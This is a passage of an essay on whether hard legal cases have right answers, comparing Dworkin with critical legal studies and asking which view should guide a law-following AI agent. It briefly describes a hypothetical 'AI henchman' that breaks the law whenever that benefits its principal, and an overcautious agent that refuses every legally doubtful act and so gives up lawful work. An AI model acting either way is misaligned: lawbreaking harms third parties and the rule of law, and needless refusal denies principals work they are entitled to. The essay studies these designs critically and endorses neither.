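# Right answers or indeterminacy: which view of hard legal cases should guide an AI agent?

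## Hard cases and the choice an AI agent faces

In legal philosophy, a hard case is one in which competent lawyers disagree about what the law requires even after studying all the relevant legal materials. Legal materials are constitutions, statutes, regulations and precedents (past court decisions), together with the accepted methods of interpreting them.

Legal philosophers have argued for half a century about what this kind of disagreement shows. Some hold that one side is right and the other mistaken, even if nobody can prove which. Others hold that the legal materials support both sides, so whoever decides the case is making a choice. The dispute also arises in court. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered whether judges should defer to a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The majority said they should not, reasoning that every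 statute, however impenetrable, has a "single, best meaning". Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that an ambiguity can mean that Congress's instructions have run out, leaving a question of policy. In *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, Capps (2025) tentatively sides with the majority, though he concedes that a broad consensus of legal scholars is against him.

Ronald Dworkin (1931–2013), an American who became professor of jurisprudence at Oxford in 1969, was the best-known defender of right answers in hard cases. He held that in a developed legal system nearly every legal question has a best answer, and he imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, with the skill and time to work it out. His main texts on this are the articles "Hard Cases" (1975) and "No Right Answer?" (1978) and the book *Law's Empire* (1986). Fallon (2013), in *In Memoriam*, recalls hearing him lecture at Oxford in the autumn of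 1975. In Fallon's account, Dworkin took apart one theory after another of what makes a statement of law true, then argued for the conclusion that made his name, that deciding hard cases requires interpretation.

Critical legal studies, a movement of left-wing American law professors, took shape in the same years. In Critical Legal Thinking's *A Conversation with Duncan Kennedy* (2015), Kennedy, one of its leading figures, traces the first conference to a dinner that the law professor David Trubek gave in autumn 1976. The conference took place in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1977. According to Harvard's *Critical Legal Studies Movement*, most of the founders had been law students in the 1960s and early 1970s, and they came out of the civil rights movement and the Vietnam protests convinced that law is inseparable from politics. Yablon (1985), in *The Indeterminacy of the Law*, describes a central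 claim of the movement: the link between authoritative legal texts and what officials do with them is loose, or "indeterminate". The boldest writers extended this to most or all legal questions, a claim known as radical indeterminacy, though some members never accepted it. The organised movement lasted little more than a decade. Its ideas still have defenders, and *Reconstructing Critical Legal Studies* urges them on the law-and-political-economy movement, which it describes as the most prominent progressive movement in law schools today.

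The two camps also disagree about what belongs among the legal materials. Dworkin argued that moral principles necessarily help to determine what the law is. Capps reaches a similar conclusion about right answers but starts from the opposite premise, that law is fundamentally a complex social practice. Including more materials does not necessarily produce more answers, since an extra principle can break a tie in one case and create a conflict in another.

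### Why an agent needs a policy for unsettled law

Nearly all of this literature is about judges, but designers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer for someone else, now face a version of the same problem. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that such an agent should be loyal to its principal, the person or body it acts for, only within the bounds of the law. A law-following AI is designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means, even when its principal wants them.

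They contrast it with what they call an AI henchman. A henchman is also loyal, but it treats a legal prohibition as just another disadvantage to weigh, and breaks the law whenever that serves its principal. It will often obey the law, because a lawsuit or a scandal would hurt the principal. The two designs behave differently when breaking the law would benefit the principal and the agent could get away with it.

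Older proposals for law-abiding machines mostly had programmers translate a few specific rules into code, which required them to decide beforehand what each rule meant. O'Keefe and colleagues think this approach is out of date, because language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. They propose instead that an agent have a general disposition to obey the law. This makes the agent far more flexible, but it also leaves the agent to resolve any ambiguity in the texts as it works.

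O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law, and do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. They think the case for their proposal is strongest when an agent exercises government power. They leave open how much legal risk an agent may run. They also list as an open research question how an agent should work out what the law requires when it is unclear. It might rely on its own considered judgment or predict how a court would rule. Either way, they add, somebody has to be able to tell a good-faith attempt to follow a reasonable interpretation from a rationalisation.

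An AI agent has to act before any court has ruled, and a ruling may never come. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many of the rules binding the executive branch of the US government are unlikely to reach a court. A judge normally hears both sides argue about something that has already happened, then issues a decision that binds the parties. The agent is deciding what to do next, may have heard only from its principal, and reaches a conclusion that binds nobody. But it also has some freedom that a judge lacks. A judge must decide a case that is properly before her, while an agent can often choose a different means to the same end, ask its principal, consult a lawyer, or decline.

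Even if no policy is specified, an agent will do something when the law is unclear, and whatever it regularly does is in effect its policy. An agent that refuses every doubtful act gives up a good deal of lawful and useful activity, while one that does whatever it can find a legal argument for permits itself too much. The second problem is especially serious if the radical critics are right that a skilled lawyer can justify nearly any result, because the agent could then find a legal argument for carrying out nearly any instruction.

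### The robot and the park

Suppose a city ordinance bans "vehicles" from a park. (H. L. A. Hart, Dworkin's predecessor at Oxford, made a version of this case famous in 1958.) The ordinance does not define the word, but its preamble names two purposes, quiet and the safety of walkers. Courts have held that a motorised wheelchair is not a vehicle and that a rental e-scooter is. An AI agent has to make a delivery with a small, slow robot, and its principal has told it to use the quickest lawful route. The quickest route runs through the park, and a longer one goes around it. No court has ruled on delivery robots, and nothing else in the legal materials mentions them.

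Some questions under this ordinance are easy. A delivery van may not drive through, and a person on foot with a parcel may. The robot is a harder case. It has wheels and a motor, carries goods, and might trip a walker, all of which suggest that it is a vehicle. But it is about as slow and quiet as the wheelchair, and it interferes little with either purpose in the preamble.

The two precedents do not settle the matter, because each could rest on more than one ground. The wheelchair may have been allowed because it is slow, or because a disabled person needs it to enjoy the park at all, a reason that does not apply to the robot. The e-scooter may have been barred because it is fast, or because it is a motorised machine that a business puts on the paths for profit. The robot can go through if speed explains both rulings, but it has to go around if the user's need explains the first and commercial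 use the second. Competent lawyers could credibly argue either way.

A park ordinance is not the kind of law that O'Keefe and colleagues worry about most, but the agent still has to take it into account because it was instructed to find a lawful route. The low stakes also make it easier to consider the legal question without thinking about catastrophe.

### Determinate, underdeterminate, indeterminate

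Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, defined how far the legal materials settle a case by comparing two sets of results. The set of imaginable results, *I*, contains every order a judge could issue, however ridiculous. The set of acceptable results, *A*, contains those a judge could square with the legal materials taken as a whole. In this notation, his definitions are as follows.

- The law is determinate in a case if *A* contains exactly one result.
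- The law is indeterminate in a case if *A* is identical with *I*, so that every imaginable result is acceptable.
- The law is underdeterminate in a case if *A* is a smaller set than *I* but still leaves a choice.

The phrase "still leaves a choice" slightly corrects Solum's wording, which requires only that *A* be a subset of *I* and not identical with it. A set with a single member usually meets that condition too, so *A* must contain more than one result to keep the three categories apart. Solum has revised some of his views since 1987, but *Indeterminacy*, his online Legal Theory Lexicon entry for law students, keeps the same three definitions.

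An award of damages shows why the middle category is useful. The law might allow a judge to award any sum within a range while ruling out both nothing and a fortune. *Determining Rights* applies this category to the American Bill of Rights. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge "the freedom of speech", but a reader can learn almost nothing from the text alone about what that freedom includes. Solum used the distinction to argue against radical indeterminacy, since a case with two acceptable results may still have many unacceptable ones.

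For the agent at the park gate, though, the middle category disappears. Its question is whether the robot may lawfully cross, and that question has only two imaginable answers, so *I* = {yes, no}. If the materials allow any answer at all, there are three possibilities for *A*:

- *A* = {yes}, and the law is determinate.
- *A* = {no}, and the law is again determinate.
- *A* = {yes, no}, which is the whole of *I*, and the law is indeterminate.

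An underdeterminate question would need more than one acceptable answer but fewer than two. So for any question of the form "is this act lawful?", either one answer is acceptable or both are, and underdeterminate and indeterminate come to the same thing. (If the materials ruled out both answers, the law would contradict itself, which is a different problem.)

This is less alarming than it sounds, because it depends on how one counts results. The Legal Theory Lexicon treats the reasoning in a court's opinion as part of the outcome, so by its count even a yes-or-no dispute has many possible results. The agent writes no opinion, so it has only the yes or no. But it can ask more than one such question, since the same ordinance can be determinate about vans and indeterminate about robots. The agent is also choosing among several acts, and because nobody doubts that going around the park is lawful,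 it may be unsure about one route and still know that it can make the delivery lawfully.

The definition of a hard case should also not assume indeterminacy. Solum offers two definitions. In one, the law is underdeterminate in a way that lets the judge choose who wins. In the other, her choice among the acceptable results substantially affects a significant practical interest of the litigants. Both assume that she has more than one acceptable result to choose from, which Dworkin denied. A definition based only on disagreement among competent lawyers avoids this assumption. It makes the robot's case hard but leaves open whether *A* has one member or two.

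### Existence, knowledge and action

People who argue about hard cases often treat three separate questions as one: whether a right answer exists, whether anyone can know what it is, and what a person or an AI agent should do in the meantime.

Capps uses three rules to separate whether a correct answer exists from whether anyone can know it. The first tells someone to pick any number between one and twenty, and no number is the correct one. The second tells her to guess which number in that range a random-number generator has selected, so a correct number exists, but she has no way even to estimate it. The third tells her to pick the number of squares that a full team of chess pieces occupies, which anyone who knows chess can work out is sixteen. Capps defends the view that law resembles the chess rule in nearly all cases, at least to the extent that a competent judge can always make a minimally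 educated guess. This is a claim about knowledge as well as existence, and someone could accept that hard cases have correct answers while doubting that judges are very good at finding them. According to the Australian legal journal Hearsay, Dworkin's own position is that there is one right answer, but it does not follow that most judges will reach it.

Disagreement among lawyers is therefore weaker evidence of indeterminacy than it first appears. It suggests that the right answer is hard to know, but there may still be one. The way lawyers talk does not settle the question either. *Dworkin, Hart, and the Problem of Theoretical Perspective* reports Dworkin's observation that lawyers argue, and judges reason, as if a question had a single right answer even when the profession is deeply divided about it. Dworkin took this practice seriously as a guide to what law is. A critic can reply that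 lawyers and judges would talk this way whether or not right answers existed, because their jobs require it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretation and Coherence in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes reasoning that establishes what the law now is from reasoning that starts from the law and arrives at the decision a court should reach. An agent needs a further step, from its conclusions about the law to its own action. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that someone who is uncertain about the law may be justified in acting on a forecast of what the courts will decide, even if it is a mistake to think that the law simply is whatever they will decide. So a believer in right answers could consistently tell the agent to follow its forecast of the courts, and a sceptic could tell it to follow its own reading, provided it picks one and sticks to it.

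Suppose Dworkin is right and the ordinance, properly interpreted, covers the robot. The agent has nothing like the skill and time of Hercules, and knowing that an answer exists is not enough for it to decide which way to turn. If the critics are right and the materials support both answers, the agent still has to pick a route. Going around takes a few minutes longer, while going through risks a fine for the principal and perhaps a bruised ankle for a walker. These consequences are the same on either theory. But when the agent consults the ordinance and the two precedents, it is estimating an answer if there is one and making a choice if there is not.

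*Dworkin on Hart*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, describes an ideal in which the law is settled in advance, so that anyone who sincerely tries to comply with it can. According to the notes, this ideal is probably out of reach, because in some areas the law is too unsettled for private citizens to know whether they are complying. A law-following AI faces the same uncertainty, but somebody has to decide beforehand how it will behave in those areas.

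## Dworkin's case that hard cases have right answers

Dworkin claimed that the law provides right answers in hard cases, but he accepted that competent judges disagree about them, that neither side can prove the other wrong, and that a real judge may well miss the right answer. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, compares a contested point of law with the question of whether Richard III murdered the princes, which has a right answer even though people still argue about it.

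The thesis also does not cover every decision judges make. If a statute sets the sentence for a crime at three to five years, the judge has no duty to pick one term in that range over another. Dworkin had in mind questions such as whether a contract is valid, whether a careless driver is liable, or whether an act is a crime. He thought that nearly all such questions in the United States and Britain have a right answer.

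To defend the claim that hard cases have right answers, Dworkin needed a theory of what makes a legal answer right and replies to people who thought no such answer could exist. Several of these replies depend on the theory.

### Rules, principles and the murdering heir

In his 1967 article "The Model of Rules", Dworkin attacked the idea that law consists only of rules. One of his main examples was the 1889 New York case *Riggs v. Palmer*. Francis Palmer had left most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Elmer, who was sixteen, knew about the will and poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing it. A court convicted Elmer of second-degree murder, but he still claimed the property, and Palmer's two daughters sued to keep it from him.

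New York's statutes on wills had no provision for heirs who murder the person who made the will. Judge Earl, writing for the majority, conceded that the statutes, read literally, gave the property to Elmer. He still ruled against Elmer, reasoning that the legislators could never have intended such a result and that every statute is subject to general maxims of the common law, including the maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Judge Gray dissented. He argued that the legislature had laid down exactly how a will could be altered or revoked, and had thereby excluded every other way. He also argued that taking the property from Elmer would in effect write a new will for a dead man and add to a punishment that the law had already imposed.

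Dworkin used the case to separate rules from principles. A rule applies in full or not at all. If a will needs two witnesses and has only one, it is invalid. *Requiem for hedgehog* (2013) describes rules as on/off, while principles have weight and need not come from any formal authority. Earl's maxim is a principle in this sense, because it counts in favour of a result without guaranteeing it. For example, Dworkin pointed out that someone who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough may acquire a legal right to cross it.

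If principles are part of the law, a judge may still have law to apply when no rule settles the case. According to an American Philosophical Association newsletter, Hart had held that law is determinate only up to a point and that judges need discretion in hard cases. Dworkin replied that Earl and Gray did not behave as if they were free to choose, since each argued that the law already favoured one side.

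*Riggs* supports this less firmly than it first seems to. Earl's first ground required only a guess about what the legislature intended. His second relied on a maxim that courts had already used, most recently when the US Supreme Court refused to let a murderer collect on his victim's life insurance. A follower of Hart could say that the maxim was law because courts had adopted it, whatever its moral merits. Most American courts also rejected the decision at first, out of concern about judicial overreach and the separation of powers, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*. It also reports a suggestion by William Meyer, who published a book on the case in 2024, that the majority acted out of outrage because Elmer served only four years.

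Dworkin can answer that the courts that rejected *Riggs* were wrong, and that a judge's anger does not make his reasons bad. But then he has to explain what makes one judge's use of principles better than another's.

### Hercules and the chain novel

To explain his view, Dworkin used an imaginary judge, Hercules, whom he introduced in "Hard Cases" (1975) and brought back in *Law's Empire* (1986). In the later book he called his theory law as integrity. It holds that judges should read the law, as far as possible, as one coherent set of principles. Stavropoulos (2017) recounts that by then Dworkin scarcely mentioned Hart, and his critics were arguing about ideas he had introduced himself instead. The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* gives an example of how integrity works. The US Constitution forbids states to take away liberty "without due process of law", and the Supreme Court has read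 this clause as protecting certain intensely private choices. Under integrity, a judge deciding whether a state may ban physician-assisted suicide must ask which principle makes the best sense of those earlier decisions.

In *Natural Law Revisited*, Dworkin (1982) sets out the method in more detail. He imagines a court that must decide, for the first time, whether a careless driver owes damages to relatives who suffer emotional harm from watching the accident.

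The judge begins by collecting the legal materials. Hercules can consider all of them, from the constitution to the details of contract law. A real judge starts with the accident cases and widens the search when a conclusion looks doubtful. The judge then frames principles that might explain those cases. One such principle might let anyone recover for emotional harm that the driver could have foreseen, while another might limit recovery to people who were in physical danger themselves.

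Next he tests each principle for fit, and discards any that leaves too much of the record unexplained. Dworkin's example is a judge who strongly favours consumers' rights. If the courts have ruled for makers of defective products in a long, unbroken line of cases, this judge cannot honestly find a principle of strong consumers' rights in them.

If several principles fit well enough, the judge chooses by justification, asking which one shows the record in the best moral light. He might prefer foreseeability to the other principle about emotional harm because it better respects the rights of people injured in accidents.

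Few worthwhile principles fit every past decision, so the judge may also treat some decisions as mistakes. Suppose the courts have always held that clients cannot sue lawyers for negligence, although patients can sue doctors. The judge thinks this unjust. He can justify the difference with a principle, such as that lawyers owe their main duty to the courts, but then he adds a principle he believes is wrong to the law. Or he can call the whole line of cases a mistake, but then he implies that past judges acted without principle, and he treats the lawyer in front of him worse than they treated every lawyer before. The judge has to decide which flaw is worse, and Dworkin gives no formula for doing so. In "Hard Cases" Dworkin adds that a mistake may keep its direct effect, so that people must still obey a misguided statute, but Hercules gives it no weight when he argues by analogy in new cases.

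Dworkin illustrates the method with a chain novel. One novelist writes the first chapter and passes it to the next, who adds another, and so on. Each must try to make the whole the best single novel it can be. Suppose a late contributor receives the opening of *A Christmas Carol* and must decide whether Scrooge is wicked by nature or a good man corrupted by capitalism. If the text rules out one reading, she has no choice. If both fit, she picks the one that makes the better book. If the deeper reading fits slightly worse, she has to weigh the added depth against the incidents that would then look like plot errors. She is creating something, but she is also constrained by what she was given, and Dworkin thought a judge was in the same position.

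The analogy shows why fit and justification are not really separate stages. Dworkin suggests that a working judge adopt a rough threshold of fit and compare the moral merits of the principles that pass it. But he warns against treating the threshold as fixed, because the judge may accept a looser fit for a principle that is far better morally. This is a serious concession, since a standard that gives way to a judge's moral views cannot do much to restrain them. Dworkin answers that consistency with the past is itself one of the judge's moral commitments. A judge who cares about treating like cases alike has his own reason to follow decisions he dislikes. This will restrain a conscientious judge, though Dworkin admits that judges who use the method can easily deceive themselves.

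Some critics worry more that fit constrains judges too much. As Dyzenhaus (2022) describes the objection in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, the theory that best explains the law in a legal system devoted to extreme injustice will be a repugnant ideology, so judges would have a legal duty to apply that ideology in hard cases. Dyzenhaus argues that Dworkin eventually gave up the view of law's authority that exposed him to this objection. The objection is less damaging to the one-right-answer thesis, because it assumes that hard cases in a wicked system have right answers, even though those answers are wicked.

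Others object that the method is undemocratic because unelected judges rely on their own moral convictions. Dworkin replies that the usual alternative is no more democratic, since a judge who believes the law doesn't settle a case must make a new rule, and he too will consult his own convictions, though about the future instead of the past. This reply seems right for hard cases. But Dworkin concedes that his method may give a judge more room to deny that an apparently easy case is easy.

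### Hercules in the park

The park ordinance is a small enough problem to work through. It bans "vehicles", and its preamble names quiet and the safety of walkers. The courts have let in a motorised wheelchair and kept out a rental e-scooter. Four theories of what the ordinance covers give these results:

| Theory | Explains the wheelchair ruling? | Explains the e-scooter ruling? | Result for the robot |
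|---|---|---|---|
| Every motorised machine on wheels is a vehicle | No | Yes | Must go around |
| Only cars, vans and the like are vehicles | Yes | No | May cross |
| A machine is a vehicle if it is fast or loud enough to endanger or disturb walkers (the hazard theory) | Yes | Yes | May cross |
| A machine is a vehicle unless somebody needs it to enjoy the park (the access theory) | Yes | Yes | Must go around |

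Hercules would drop the first two theories because each contradicts a ruling. Someone who favoured the second could try to save it by calling the e-scooter ruling a mistake, but with only two precedents, that would mean rejecting half the case law. If there were two hundred, rejecting one would weaken the theory only slightly.

The hazard and access theories both explain the two rulings, so Hercules would look at the rest of the record. The preamble favours the hazard theory, which relies on exactly the purposes stated there. The access theory relies on a purpose that the preamble omits, although the city's other laws might supply it, for instance by guaranteeing disabled people the use of public places. If the city licenses motorised ice-cream carts in the same park, the access theory fits the record even less well.

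Even this comparison requires a judgment about what an interpretation must fit. Dworkin imagines one judge who thinks it must match the opinions that earlier judges wrote, and another who thinks it need only match how those judges decided their cases. If the opinion in the wheelchair case emphasised the rider's disability, the first judge would count that in favour of the access theory, while the second might ignore it.

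If both theories fit well enough, Hercules must ask which makes the ordinance a better piece of law. Moral judgment matters most at this stage. The hazard theory leaves people free to use the park as they like unless they bother somebody else. But it protects the wheelchair user only by accident. She may enter because her chair is slow, and a faster model might count as a vehicle. The access theory gives her a claim to the park as a member of the public. It also prevents a business from saving a few minutes by putting a small risk on walkers who gain nothing from the delivery. But it bans harmless machines merely because nobody in the park needs them.

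The hazard theory is stronger on these facts, mainly because of the preamble. A judge who felt strongly about equal access could still reasonably accept the poorer fit and send the robot around. Dworkin would say that either this judge or one who adopted the hazard theory is right. The method gives an ordinary reader a list of the considerations that matter and a ranking she can defend, but no way to convince a competent opponent. Because she has only two precedents and a preamble to go on, her answer also depends unusually heavily on her moral views.

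### A contract signed on a Sunday

*No Right Answer?* addresses whether a hard case can have a right answer, rather than how a judge might find it. Dworkin imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim signed a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. Hardly any of the legislators thought about Sundays when they voted, and the community is divided on whether signing on that day is sacrilegious.

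"Valid contract" is what Dworkin calls a dispositive concept. Judges have at least a provisional duty to decide one way if the concept applies and the other way if it does not. Lawyers talk as though every exchange of promises either is or is not a valid contract. Dworkin calls this assumption the bivalence thesis. If the thesis holds, Tom's case has a right answer even if nobody knows it.

Let *p* be the proposition that Tom's contract is valid, and ~*p* its logical negation, which is true exactly when *p* is false. People who deny that Tom's case has a right answer might mean either of two things.

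They might mean that a third category exists between valid and invalid contracts. Then "the contract is invalid" is a separate proposition, *r*, rather than ~*p*, and both *p* and *r* can be false. Asking whether the contract is valid or invalid would be like asking whether Tom is young or old when he is middle-aged.

Or they might accept that there is no third category and still hold that neither *p* nor ~*p* is true. This is like asking whether Tom is middle-aged when he is on the border.

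Dworkin imagines a legal system in which a contract can be valid, invalid or "inchoate". Judges must enforce a contract if both parties are over twenty-one and must refuse to enforce it if either is under sixteen. If the younger party is between sixteen and twenty, the contract is inchoate, and the judge may enforce it or not as she thinks right. In that system "not valid" does not mean "invalid", because an eighteen-year-old's contract is neither valid nor invalid. The judge is not required to enforce it or to refuse.

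He denies that American or English law works like this. Lawyers treat "not valid" as the plain opposite of "valid", and they have no word like "inchoate". His explanation is that a judge may have a duty to enforce a contract, a duty not to, or no duty either way, and lawyers use concepts such as validity to close the gap between the two duties. Tennis players use "in" and "out" in the same way, so that every serve gets a call.

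At least one category in real law looks like an exception but does not hurt Dworkin's case. In many places a contract with a minor is "voidable", so the minor may cancel it or keep it. Once she has chosen, the judge again has a duty to decide one way or the other. Dworkin's evidence is mostly about how lawyers speak, and he calls it powerful but not conclusive. It covers the robot, since lawyers recognise nothing between an act that is an offence and an act that is not.

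### Vague words

The claim that neither *p* nor ~*p* is true is harder to dismiss, and many lawyers support it by pointing to vagueness. "Sacrilegious" has no sharp boundary, so it seems that a statute containing the word can have no definite effect on a borderline contract.

Dworkin replies that the effect of a statute depends on more than the meaning of its words. Lawyers also use rules of interpretation, and some of these settle what to do when a word is vague. One deliberately conservative example he gives is the rule that a vague statute changes the law only in the cases its words indisputably cover. Under this rule, if it is not true that Sunday contracts are sacrilegious, the judge must treat them as not sacrilegious, and Tom wins. Dworkin uses the rule, without recommending it, to show that a vague word need not leave the law unsettled.

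An obvious reply is that the core rule is also vague. If all contracts were lined up from the plainly sacrilegious to the plainly innocent, the statement "this contract is sacrilegious" would be true at the first end and neither true nor false around the middle. Somewhere between those points, it would be unclear whether the statement was true or neither, and a judge following the core rule would not know how to decide. A further rule for those cases would have its own unclear border, and so would every rule after it.

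Dworkin's answer uses his opponent's own scheme, in which every such statement is true, false or neither:

| "The contract is sacrilegious" | "It is true that the contract is sacrilegious" |
|---|---|
| True | True |
| False | False |
| Neither | False |

"Neither" never appears in the right-hand column. The core rule depends only on that column, so it always yields an instruction.

This argument works against an opponent who insists on exactly three truth values. Dworkin predicts in a footnote that it won't satisfy someone who thinks the border between "true" and "neither" is itself blurred. He concedes that a judge may be unsure which side of the border a contract falls on. But he thinks this is a problem for his opponent, who has to show that the border cases have no answer, while a believer in right answers can say that they are merely difficult. This is a fair point about the burden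 of proof, and it defeats the argument that vague words guarantee indeterminacy, but it does not establish that a sharp border exists.

Critics can also point out that real courts use nothing as tidy as the core rule. They appeal to "intention" and "purpose", which are vague too, and they disagree about which rules of interpretation to follow. Dworkin treats all of this as further information. The question becomes whether Tom's contract is valid given the statute, its vague word, the legislators' state of mind, and everything courts have written about interpretation, and he sees no reason yet to doubt that it has an answer. But the answer must rest on something, which for Dworkin is the best justification of the whole record, so at this point his reply to the argument from vagueness depends on Hercules.

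In the park example, the core rule would let the robot cross, because it is not indisputably a vehicle. But a rental e-scooter is not indisputably a vehicle either, and the courts kept it out. The core rule therefore fits the courts' past decisions badly, and Hercules could reject it by the same test he applies to theories of the ordinance.

### When lawmakers are silent

Legal positivists hold that law exists only because of human acts, such as issuing a command or accepting a custom. Let *L*(*p*) mean that somebody has done whatever it takes to make *p* law. If nobody has decided anything about Sunday contracts, *L*(*p*) and *L*(~*p*) are both false. It seems to follow that neither *p* nor ~*p* is true.

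Dworkin argues that the usual forms of positivism imply the reverse. They hold that *p* is true exactly when *L*(*p*) is true, so if *L*(*p*) is false, *p* is false and ~*p* is true. So when lawmakers have been silent, the right answer is that Tom's contract is not valid.

The same reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion, which is a problem for positivists. If we start from "the contract is not valid", the law's silence makes that statement false, and so the contract is valid. A positivist can escape by saying that prohibitions need a lawmaking act but permissions do not, so whatever nobody has forbidden is lawful. Dworkin doubts that this describes areas such as negligence, which courts have built up case by case, and in any event it would still produce answers.

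To get a real gap, a positivist needs a different view, in which silence makes a proposition neither true nor false. Dworkin supplies one with a game in which Dickens scholars agree to talk about David Copperfield as if he were real. Under strict rules, they may assert only what Dickens wrote or implied and deny only what he ruled out, so it is neither true nor false that David had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth. If the rules are loosened to let them assert whatever best explains what Dickens established, the question probably has an answer, even though the text is the same.

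So the number of gaps depends on the rules that the participants follow. Dworkin says that which rules a country's lawyers follow is a question of fact, and he thinks that American and British lawyers play something close to the looser game. *Riggs* makes this look too simple, because Earl played by the looser rules and Gray by stricter ones. If lawyers disagree about the rules, surveying their habits may not settle which game they are playing. Dworkin would then need to argue, as Hercules would, that the looser game makes better sense of legal practice as a whole.

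### Truth without proof

Dworkin thought the most influential argument against him was also the simplest. According to this argument, no right answer can exist if reasonable lawyers still disagree once they know all the facts. The argument assumes what he calls the demonstrability thesis, that a proposition cannot be true if nobody can demonstrate it after all the hard facts are known. Hard facts are physical facts and facts about how people behave and think. To demonstrate a proposition is to give arguments that nobody who understands the language could rationally reject.

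This follows if hard facts are the only facts, but Dworkin sees no reason to grant that. Slavery might be unjust even if nobody thought so. He returns to the Dickens scholars and their looser rules instead of trying to prove that moral facts exist. The scholars give reasons, often agree, and can tell a good argument from a poor one even when they disagree. Suppose a philosopher tells them that there are no facts about which story is most coherent. If he joins the game, he too will soon think some readings are better than others and be able to say why. Dworkin asks why the philosopher should give up those beliefs when he stops playing.

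In 1982 Dworkin added a quicker objection, that nobody can demonstrate the demonstrability thesis in the sense it requires. He also distinguished two kinds of sceptic. An external sceptic thinks that moral and legal judgments never describe anything objective. Dworkin compares accepting this view to learning that chess is not a cosmic struggle between light and darkness, which would not change how anyone plays. An internal sceptic argues from within the practice that a particular question has no best answer, as a critic might say that nothing in the value of *Hamlet* depends on whether Hamlet and Ophelia were lovers. Only the internal sceptic gives a judge grounds to reason differently, and he has to argue for his conclusion case by case or find an argument that covers all of law at once. Dworkin could not think of a plausible general argument.

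Dworkin is right to reject the demonstrability thesis, which is a poor argument, but his Dickens game is less convincing as support for right answers. The game succeeds largely in the sense that players with the same training agree, and hard cases are the ones where agreement fails. Disagreement also matters more in law than in the game, because Tom may lose money over it. Dworkin concedes that law requires moral as well as narrative consistency, and that this may give a sceptic extra grounds for calling the results subjective.

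### Ties

Dworkin did accept that a legal question could have no right answer in one situation, when the arguments on each side are exactly equal. The Dickens scholars would face such a tie if somebody asked whether David had type-A blood. Nothing in the novel makes that more or less likely, so even under the looser rules they should neither assert it nor deny it. Such gaps become rarer as the novel gives more detail, and are more common when a question has little to do with what the author wrote.

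Dworkin argues from this that legal ties are rare. A modern legal system, like a very long novel, has so much already settled that two theories that disagree about a new case are unlikely to fit the past decisions equally well. Even if they do, one may still be morally better. A utilitarian, who judges everything by pleasure and pain, could imagine two rules with exactly equal consequences but would hardly expect to find them in practice. Someone who thinks the law should treat people with equal respect may be unsure which of two ideas of equal respect is better, but Dworkin finds it hard to see what she could mean by calling them exactly tied.

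The argument from detail is weaker than it looks, because exact ties are rare only if fit is a fine scale on which small differences count. In 1982 Dworkin advised judges to treat fit as a rough threshold and not to compare it any further once two theories had passed. Theories will then often tie on fit, as the hazard and access theories nearly did in the park example, and moral judgment has to separate them. So the rarity of ties depends mainly on morality. Dworkin acknowledges that a thorough moral sceptic will get no help from morality and will find more cases without answers. He also mentions that two moral positions might be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. More detail in the record would not resolve that problem.

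Dworkin also did not think that anyone could settle whether some hard cases lack right answers by searching the law reports. Judges argue in every opinion and dissent that one side has the better case. If a scholar called a particular case a tie, other lawyers would dispute it. His opponents therefore need a philosophical argument that rival theories often fit a developed legal system equally well, and that there is often no moral basis for ranking the ones that do. Dworkin did not believe that anyone had produced such an argument, but he admitted that he had not shown it to be impossible.

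## The critical legal studies case for pervasive indeterminacy

Dworkin wanted his opponents to produce a general argument that rival theories often fit the law equally well. The critical legal scholars instead worked mostly from examples in ordinary contract, criminal and constitutional law. They tried to show that a competent lawyer can use a few techniques, which work in every field of law, to build a respectable argument for either side.

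Critical legal scholars differed on how indeterminate the law is. The statements Solum collects range from Duncan Kennedy's cautious remark in 1976 that any system of rules and exceptions contains some indeterminacy to Clare Dalton's claim in 1985 that legal doctrine cannot give determinate answers to particular disputes. Mark Tushnet wrote in 1983 that a reasonably skilled lawyer can reach any result he wants in any "interesting" case. The critical scholars' techniques are clearer than their thesis, and Joseph Singer complained in "The Player and the Cards" (1984) that everyone was confused about what they meant.

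### Rules and counter-rules

The simplest technique is to counter one rule with another. Critical scholars took it from the legal realists, American writers of the 1920s and 1930s who doubted that rules explain what judges decide. One of them, Karl Llewellyn, listed pairs of opposed maxims for reading statutes. *Indeterminacy: I Hardly Knew Thee* (Hegland, 1991) gives an example in which one maxim forbids a court to go beyond a statute's text and the other lets it do so to carry out the statute's purpose.

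Contract law has similar pairs of rules. Suppose a builder stops halfway through a job and demands more money for the same work, and the owner agrees. A promise normally binds only if the other side gives something in return, called consideration. The builder has given nothing new, so the owner need not pay the extra. But a second rule allows a court to find that the parties cancelled the old contract and made a new one at the higher price. Kennedy, whom Solum quotes, observed that this rule covers almost exactly the same situations as the first. Singer added that judges can move the line between a rule and its exceptions, or invent a new exception.

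A pair of opposed rules leaves the result open only if nothing else guides the choice between them. Kennedy thought a skilful judge used the two contract rules to decide, without admitting it, whether the builder had put improper pressure on the owner. But the law already has a doctrine about improper pressure, called duress, so a legal standard may be deciding these cases. Llewellyn thought judges were constrained in choosing between his maxims too, since, as Hegland notes, he believed they also had to justify a reading by the good sense of the situation.

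### Broad and narrow readings of a precedent

A court decides a case on particular facts, and a later judge has to work out which of those facts mattered. *Riggs v. Palmer*, the case of the murdering heir, can be read narrowly as holding that a murderer may not inherit from his victim, or broadly as holding that nobody may profit from his own wrong.

Suppose an heir kills his grandfather by careless driving. He inherits under the narrow reading, because he is not a murderer, but may inherit nothing under the broad one. Both readings explain why Elmer Palmer lost, and both use accepted methods, since courts regularly confine some precedents to their facts and draw general principles from others. Felix Cohen, another realist, concluded in 1931 that every judicial decision is a choice between rules that fit all the past cases but conflict in the new one.

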